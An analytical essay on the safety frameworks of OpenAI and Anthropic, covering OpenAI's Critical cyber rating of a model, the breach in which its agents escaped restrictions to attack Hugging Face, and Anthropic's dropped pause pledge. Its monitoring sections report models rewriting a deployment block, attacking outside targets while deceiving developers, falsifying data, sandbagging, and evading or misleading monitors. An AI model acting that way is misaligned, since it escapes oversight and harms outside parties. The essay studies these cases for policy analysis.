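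OpenAI had not rated any of the models involved Critical, so the breach shows that a developer can lose control of a model before it reaches the level at which the framework requires safeguards throughout development. It doesn't show that the threshold was in the wrong place, because the damage was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Testing for dangerous capabilities was itself dangerous, since the testers had to let the models attack something.

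### From warning to release

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 July | OpenAI's agents prepare and carry out the attack on Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week training pause, a hold on its largest planned run and a coming rewrite of its framework |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
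| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI based its conclusion on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, and published its warning the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

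The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

The rating may not have caused this pause, and OpenAI might well have paused without a framework. In its September account, OpenAI says it paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its infrastructure, but it doesn't say when the pause began. On 5 August, two days before the warning about Astra, a member of its technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

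Other measures clearly followed from the warning. After the breach, OpenAI required monitoring when its strongest models used tools in training or evaluations. On 7 August it extended this to every use of Astra with tools, and it applied its strictest security rules to all work with the model. It also delayed the release, citing the Critical threshold as the reason.

The run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so it resumed work on a successor four days before it formally rated Astra Critical. But OpenAI said the new security requirements were in place when the run restarted. It continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

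### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI started with ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested.

A perfect score on old flaws is weak evidence, because a model may have seen the solutions in its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case where Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took control of the target program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while using far less text. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

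The expert assessments most closely matched the threshold's wording about unknown flaws in many hardened systems. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the public release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

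It is debatable whether one browser and one operating system amount to "many" hardened systems. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI on a wider range of real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This may be because Astra had less time in these tests, or because Irregular meant something stricter by "fully hardened".

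OpenAI could have left Astra at High under a strict reading of the threshold. It chose the more cautious Critical rating, which required stronger safeguards. Some critics suspect that danger ratings also work as advertising, but Astra's near-complete success on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range makes the cautious reading more convincing.

Astra's other capabilities rose much less. On a test of predicting which variants of a harmless virus would assemble properly, it scored 0.528, compared with 0.529 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated Astra High in biology, where no test result exceeded the company's indicative levels for Critical. It rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement. A developer that had tracked only biology would have seen little reason to prepare for a higher level of risk.

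### Safeguards against misuse

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, and tested it on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra, because OpenAI's automated attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise one attacker's style.

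A refusal rate of 91.5% would not by itself stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. But OpenAI ran this test without its classifiers, and it can also restrict or ban accounts that keep trying. Four outside companies tested the whole set of safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search, which had access to Astra's reasoning and the internal safety rules, did find new jailbreaks that helped with developing attacks. The company added protections against them before release.

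The strongest control limited who could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI began with a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders. Defenders use demonstration attacks to check whether a flaw is dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests to build one, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Much of the protection therefore depends on OpenAI choosing trustworthy users and on nobody stealing their accounts.

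OpenAI acknowledges in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that these limits will prevent some legitimate work on repairing vulnerabilities. The safeguards can also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

### Safeguards against the model's own actions

After the breach, OpenAI tested whether its models would repeat the behaviour. It took the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second copy of the answer in a part of the testing system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the hidden copy in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with both models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times with Astra and 73 times with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34 cases, Astra rewrote a rule that had blocked it from deploying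 unreviewed code.

Outside testers were less sure that Astra would behave well elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute gave it difficult security exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes inventing identities to deceive software developers. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Clear rules evidently help a great deal, but the Hugging Face breach began when agents got around existing restrictions.

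Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. The model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, and 51% at the highest, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. OpenAI's bait test has the same weakness, because a model would leave the bait alone whether it had learned to respect limits or to recognise bait.

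If training can't settle the question, monitoring matters more. OpenAI's monitors check Astra's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable systems. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, or they must pause the work. This system accounts for OpenAI's monitoring overhead of roughly 20%. OpenAI put a similar system on the public version, but it can't automatically pause some kinds of customer traffic, and a harmful action may happen before the monitor reacts.

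Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors rely heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. Astra writes less reasoning and can do more without writing any. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it warned that the estimate might be inflated. Astra is much better at following instructions about what its reasoning should look like, and a misaligned model could use that ability to mislead a monitor.

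Monitors that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning did much better. In the bait test, such a monitor caught every successful attack when OpenAI told Astra to attack. In another exercise, OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage the company's systems, and a purpose-built monitor with the full record missed almost nothing. But in the system OpenAI actually uses, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert, which summons the security team.

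Sandbagging is harder to catch because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of these answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

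OpenAI found these weaknesses mostly by instructing Astra to misbehave, and it has not reported Astra hiding its abilities unprompted. Even so, the finding weakens premise 3, that developers can detect an approaching threshold in time. The problem doesn't affect Astra's cyber rating, because a model can't produce a working attack by underperforming. It could affect the lower ratings in biology and self-improvement, which are accurate only if Astra performed as well as it could. OpenAI says it won't accept further loss of monitorability beyond "a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it hasn't said what the limit is.

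### Whether the safeguards were ready

OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold long before Astra but hadn't decided what to do when a model reached it. Version 2 of its framework lists the kinds of safeguards the company expects to need for High capability. For Critical cyber capability, its only instruction is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in April 2025 that the company hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI still hadn't published a response when the warning came sixteen months later.

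A defender of the framework can point out that the threshold worked. Staff tested the model before release, recognised the danger and told the public within a day. The company then delayed a valuable product, spent heavily on security and restricted the most dangerous features. Without a threshold, the managers who wanted to launch Astra and those who wanted to wait would have had to argue about where the danger began as well as what to do about it.

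There is also an argument for leaving the safeguards unspecified. In April 2025 nobody at OpenAI could have known that agents would use a software store as a message board, and a detailed list written then might have missed the most important controls. Anthropic abandoned detailed lists for future models for a similar reason. An instruction to halt is a sensible default when nobody knows what protection would be adequate, because the developer can't continue until it has found out.

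But a developer that writes its standard after a model has crossed the threshold already has a finished product waiting, which gives it a strong reason to choose a standard it can meet quickly. OpenAI decided what safeguards Astra needed, built them and judged them sufficient, all within 27 days of its warning. Anthropic took at least seven months to put its ASL-3 protections in place. OpenAI may have been faster because it had prepared well or because it set a lower standard, and outsiders can't tell which because there is no published Critical standard.

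There is good evidence that OpenAI had prepared for misuse. It released its first model with High cyber capability in February 2026 and improved the safeguards with each later release. By September it had been working on safeguards that were in public use for about seven months, close to the shorter estimate for ASL-3. OpenAI also found in retrospective tests that the protections on its products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. It spent part of the extra weeks in August strengthening this existing system.

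The internal safeguards were much less ready. OpenAI introduced stronger isolation for its test environments, monitoring of all cyber evaluations, encryption for copies of Astra and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. It did most of this after the breach exposed the gaps. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that keeping close track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI had the technology to do this but had applied it only to the work it considered riskiest.

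The order of events was therefore fortunate. Without the breach, OpenAI would probably have tested its first Critical model in much the same environment that weaker models had escaped in July. The framework gave OpenAI a reason to stop and check, but the company learned what to fix from the breach. This supports the argument for preparing early, since a developer can't count on a small accident to reveal the gaps before a more capable model arrives.

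OpenAI also had little warning. Its previous formal signal was the High rating in February, six months before it found that it couldn't rule out Critical. That was enough time to extend existing safeguards to a stronger model, but the company used little of it to decide what a Critical model would require.

OpenAI's planned rewrite of the framework may fill this gap. Axios noted that most of the existing document dates to 2023, and OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that covered safeguards throughout training. But OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after announcing the rewrite, and in early December its only public rule for its next Critical model was still to halt until it had specified a standard.

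## What a promise to hold back commits a developer to

Premise 5 is that a developer will hold back if its safeguards aren't ready. Developers have promised less than many readers of their frameworks assumed. OpenAI can relax its requirements if a rival has a dangerous model without comparable protection, and Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause in February 2026. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations, but neither covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a company would feel most pressure to continue.

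### Commitments, goals and forecasts

Frameworks contain statements of very different strength, sometimes within one paragraph:

- A binding commitment has no exception for what other companies do. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic wrote of its safeguards against non-novel weapons, "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections".
- A conditional commitment applies only in stated circumstances. If Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, it promises in the same document to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" to contain catastrophic risk.
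- A public goal is a target that the developer announces and reports on. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal to become at least as good as its bounty hunters at finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027. The company had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and it finished in October 2026. If it had missed the date, it would have had to admit this, but not to delay a model.
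- A forecast describes what the developer thinks will happen. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote of Critical capability, "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level".

OpenAI's forecast was wrong. The company rated Astra Critical about sixteen months later, under the same version of the framework. This broke no promise, because "we expect" states only an expectation, but a reader in 2025 could easily have taken it for a promise.

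A developer can end even a binding commitment by changing the policy that contains it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A commitment can also leave out what happens if the company fails to meet it. GovAI notes that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet even the commitments it now makes regardless of what its rivals do.

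### Exceptions for careless rivals

The idea of an exception dates from the first frameworks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) reproduces METR's 2023 advice on what to do if cautious companies slow down and incautious ones rush ahead. METR thought a developer might then continue if it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would also have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

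Anthropic's first policy had a much narrower exception. According to GovAI, the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. A footnote in the second version widened the exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate.

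OpenAI's exception covers both High and Critical capability. The company must first rigorously confirm that another developer has a model at that level without comparable safeguards. It can then adjust its own requirements in that area if it meets three conditions:

- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

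OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's footnote was, because it requires a confirmed event instead of a prediction and sets a minimum level of protection. But that minimum depends on the rival's safeguards, so if the rival has almost none, OpenAI could keep its promise with very weak ones, as long as it also met the condition about overall risk.

That condition has a weakness too. Companies might regard a 5% increase in total risk as too small to be meaningful. If ten successive decisions each raised the existing total by 5%, they would together raise it by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though every company could truthfully say it had added little.

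### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic originally promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to scale outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The promise appears in a passage of its 2023 policy that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

By May 2025 the policy set out steps for a model that needed ASL-3 protections before they were ready. Anthropic would first look for a temporary measure that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or using a weaker model for one subject. If that failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. A lack of protections against misuse would not by itself stop training. The company thought it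 would rarely need the harsher steps.

The higher thresholds were the main difficulty. A model that could greatly help a state weapons programme, or dramatically speed up AI research, would have needed ASL-4 protections, which Anthropic had never fully defined. Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, says the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to secure the models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it so much that the effect would be similar.

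Anthropic gave three reasons for the change when it published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Its tests couldn't show whether models were dangerous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company could hardly meet the higher requirements alone. It could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to satisfy easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

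Instead, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said "we cannot commit to following ... unilaterally." The table compares the two versions at each level of danger.

| Capability | Required of Anthropic in version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.0 | Recommended to the industry in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make weapons | ASL-3 protections | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that users and thieves won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
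| Helping expert teams to make much worse weapons | ASL-4 protections, not yet defined | Protections as strong as ASL-3 for more kinds of use, plus policy advice | The same argument to a higher standard, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
| Dramatically speeding up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a case that the risk from misaligned goals is acceptable | Research on stronger security, central logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and Risk Reports | A strong argument covering states, employees and the models themselves, probably with security near SL4 |

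Anthropic changed its starting point for future protections without weakening any it already had. As GovAI explains, the old policy set a high standard that Anthropic could lower if competitors were careless. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts from a lower standard and adopts a higher one if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead.

### When pausing alone lowers the risk

Anthropic's main justification is a collective-action problem, in which no company can get a good outcome by acting alone. Society cares about the total risk from all developers. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

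Whether a pause helps depends on how the rival responds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by continuing, and a careless rival adds 6. If the careful developer pauses alone, the rival adds *x* more points, because it attracts more staff and customers and has less safety research to draw on. The table gives the total chance of a catastrophe in each case.

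| | Careless rival continues | Careless rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer continues | 8% | 2% |
| Careful developer pauses | 6% + *x* | 0% |

If the rival continues, a pause by the careful developer lowers the total risk only when *x* is less than 2. The total falls from 8% to 7% if *x* is 1, but rises to 9% if *x* is 3.

If the careful developer is far ahead, *x* is probably small, since the rival can't yet build anything as dangerous. It could be negative if the rival makes progress by copying the leader, because the pause would then slow both developers. The argument against pausing is strongest when the rival is close behind, doesn't depend on the leader's work, and benefits a lot from the leader's safety research.

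A pause might also persuade the rival to stop, or a government to make it stop. If *x* is 3 and the chance that either happens is *q*, the expected risk after a pause is 9% × (1 − *q*), which is below 8% when *q* is more than one in nine. So a modest chance of persuading others can justify a pause that would otherwise raise the risk.

Karnofsky thinks the chance is poor. A company will probably reach a point where it can't show its models are safe long before it can convince others they are dangerous, and he expects that people would see a pause during that period as crying wolf. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer a joint pause to a race but each is tempted to cheat. He thinks some companies near the frontier would simply see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He doesn't rule out that a lone pause could someday be the best way to raise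 the alarm, but he doesn't want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

thezvi objects that a company changes its rivals' behaviour by saying such things. If the developer best known for caution announces that cooperation is hopeless, others will be less willing to bear costs for safety. In the example, the announcement itself lowers *q*. Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of *x* or *q*, although the case for dropping the pledge depends on both.

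Appendix A of version 3.0 follows the logic of the table. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or loses its lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. That delay would last until Anthropic's protections are at least as good as theirs.

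If instead one careless competitor is six months behind, Anthropic has no secure lead and its competitors aren't all careful, so neither promise to delay applies. A third commitment still applies if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything. The company also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Version 3.4 still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

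### How costly triggers discourage honest testing

Karnofsky has another objection to the old pledge, which would apply even if Anthropic had no rivals. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold forces a company to stop, the company has a strong reason not to declare it. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

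This is a serious point, especially coming from someone inside the company. In the month version 3.0 appeared, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed either of the next thresholds, while admitting that its evidence was weaker than it would like. No outsider can tell how much the burden that the opposite answer would have brought influenced that decision.

Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest in Risk Reports if its conclusions had no drastic consequences. The August 2026 report supports his prediction to some extent, since Anthropic used it to raise one risk rating, correct another and disclose the unfiltered contractor traffic. But admitting to a higher risk is easy partly because doing so no longer requires the company to do much about it.

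OpenAI's experience with Astra, however, shows that a developer doesn't always deny a danger to avoid a halt. The company rated the model Critical, which triggered a halt, when it could have defended a rating of High. But OpenAI could write the missing safeguards standard itself, so it had some control over how long the halt would last.

Another solution is to keep the consequence but let someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has moved only slightly towards this and still makes the decision itself. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's notes on version 3.2.

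### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Few critics say that Anthropic should have kept the pledge just because it had made it. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic quoted by thezvi, thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he objects that people had relied on it. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company so that it couldn't back out later. When one critic complained in an online discussion that the pause conditions were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy.

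On this view, Anthropic benefited from a promise that it later treated as a plan. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic quoted in the post, says that the company and its staff used the commitments to dismiss objections, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. If so, the harm was already done when Anthropic changed the policy, because some people would have chosen different jobs or different laws. thezvi concludes that Anthropic should now say it is "intending" to do things, not "committed" to them.

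Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy included the exceptions from the beginning and that Anthropic said it would revise the document. Karnofsky says he never saw a voluntary pause as a core goal of these policies. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards quickly, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to create agreement about the risks. But he accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for this.

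Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, goes further in comments that thezvi reproduces. He says that the first policy and many staff members' statements made the commitments sound much more "ironclad" than they were, and that this reflected poor judgement, including his own. He disputes that Hubinger's remark was a claim about how firm the commitments were, and he thinks the new policy is better than the old one. The critics have a strong case that Anthropic made its commitments sound firmer than they were, since even its defenders concede much of this. They have a weaker case that the old policy would have made anyone safer if Anthropic had kept it.

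GovAI, more concerned with what happens next, thinks Anthropic has become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a pledge to pause would have caused a scandal, while publishing a report in which it admits to high risk and justifies going ahead will attract less attention. Other companies might weaken their own promises without publishing reports like Anthropic's new ones. Anthropic also sets its own goals and grades its own progress. GovAI suggests further commitments that would add relatively little burden, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before the release of the most capable models.

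Even so, GovAI ended up more positive than it began. It had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If the company had kept the pledge and then used the exception, it would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. GovAI preferred that Anthropic back away from the pledge openly rather than keep a promise it wouldn't honor.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), published in July, gives some sign of a wider retreat. One of its examples is that AI companies are more willing to work with armed forces, which has little to do with pledges to pause. The article doesn't show that Anthropic's change led other companies to weaken their frameworks.

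It is also uncertain whether public goals motivate a company as much as a threat to stop training. Karnofsky compares the new goals to a runner's personal record and the old requirements to a world record, and says he runs a faster 5K when he aims for the personal record. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak, because the whole company knew it had to meet the ASL-3 standard. He thinks fear of embarrassment was the main motivation, and that public goals can preserve it. Anthropic finished its jailbreak-finding goal almost three months early. But it had chosen that goal partly because it looked achievable, so this is little evidence about goals that would require the company to give up something valuable.

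The broadest attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It alleges that Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and concludes that the company "is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

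The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the leaders of several groups that campaign for a pause. As Constantin notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), they also include Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI development. People who agree on little else can all distrust Anthropic, but they are unlikely to agree on what it should promise instead.

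Anthropic announced the February change, explained it and recorded it in a changelog, and its chief scientist defended it in the press, so "quietly" is a poor description. The word better fits some smaller changes, such as the removal of nuclear and radiological weapons from the thresholds, for which Anthropic gave no reason. The statement's other charge, that Anthropic is racing towards a danger it warns about, doesn't depend on how openly it changed its policy. Anthropic's defence against that charge is the collective-action argument, which depends on how much worse its rivals would become without Anthropic.

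### What staff fear and what Anthropic did next

A week later, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. She based this on more than two dozen sources, who said that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors.

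Some of the insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and several feared that executives would put profit first. The report relies on anonymous sources and gives no figure for "many", so it can't show how common these views are. But it is consistent with what OpenAI and outside testers had already published about Astra, whose reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

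The report also shows a limit of promises that cover only release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Yet if Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significantly more risk than its public ones, version 3.0 specifically requires it to publish a discussion of the model within 30 days. Anthropic has to stop using or improving the model only if one of the promises in Appendix A applies. OpenAI's rule for Critical models covers development as well as release.

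Neither company made a new commitment in response to the report. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", wording that leaves the decision entirely with the company.

Six days later, Anthropic postponed its newest model to develop more protections, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Johnson also reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

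Amodei announced the delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposes principles for AI legislation. According to Johnson, Amodei also urged federal pauses in AI training. These proposals partly answer a complaint GovAI and thezvi both made in the spring, that a company which blames its rivals for its own retreat should campaign loudly for rules that bind everyone.

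The delay shows that a company can hold back without a general pledge to do so, and OpenAI's two-week training pause in August may show this too. But the delay ends when Amodei is satisfied, which outsiders can't check. In April, thezvi promised to publicly admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. This delay is short, at six weeks, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news.

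## Whether the promises have been kept and what the law adds

Anthropic has admitted to four small lapses under its first policy. The later and more serious allegations against Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google are mostly disputes about what a promise meant, and no court or regulator has ruled on any of them. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow their own frameworks, but it lets them decide what their frameworks require.

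### The lapses Anthropic reported

When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024, it listed four lapses. Three have come up already: the late round of tests, the missing elicitation techniques and the missing sixfold buffer. In the fourth, Anthropic replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy with others that it thought better represented work taking an expert two to eight hours. On one reading of the policy, Anthropic should have amended it before changing the tasks.

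Anthropic judged that the lapses had created no more than minimal risk. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track its compliance. The matter is closed, although Anthropic itself found the lapses, assessed them and chose the remedy.

Anthropic responded to both the late tests and the missing buffer by relaxing the relevant rule. It had respectable reasons both times, but if a company loosens each rule it fails to meet, its compliance record will improve without any change in its behaviour. Anthropic has since given its staff more ways to report breaches, and in early 2026 it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

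### The risk discussion of Claude Mythos Preview

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required the company to publish an explanation of how a new model changed the analysis in its latest Risk Report in either of two cases. The first was when it publicly deployed a model that it determined was "significantly more capable" than those in the report. The second was when it determined that an internal model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, in which case it had 30 days to publish.

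Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 took effect, and published the discussion 42 days later, on 7 April. It announced Project Glasswing the same day and said that some of its partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, alleges that giving the model to those partners was already a public deployment, so the discussion was due then. Separately, it alleges that Anthropic may have missed the 30-day deadline for internal models. The post presents the first allegation as probably right and the second as uncertain.

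On the first, a commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use a model, and they couldn't use this one. Others pointed out that Anthropic cited the rule on public deployment in its system card to explain why it was publishing the discussion. If access for about 40 more organisations counted as public, it is hard to see why access for the first partners, which included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, did not.

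The second allegation is harder to establish because the 30 days ran from Anthropic's own determination, and the policy set no deadline for making one. Anthropic had found that the risk from misalignment was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Whether that is a "significant" extra risk depends on whether the word describes the size of the risk or of the increase. The author asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, which answered that there was a strong case that the rule had applied, but the author considered this answer overconfident.

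Nobody has settled either question. Anthropic changed its approach to such updates in version 3.3, in May, but its summary of the changes doesn't mention the dispute. The delay probably did little harm. The drafting is a bigger concern, because a deadline doesn't constrain a company much if the company decides when the countdown starts, and this one was supposed to cover models that outsiders can't see.

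### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when the company makes large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as reaching that level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announces that the company was activating the associated safeguards and describes many protections against misuse by customers. For internal use, OpenAI relied mainly on monitoring that reviewed the model's work afterwards. It acknowledged that this monitoring could not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report".

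OpenAI responded in the same document that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that High cyber capability alone required the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied and that its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the judgement about autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said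 that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

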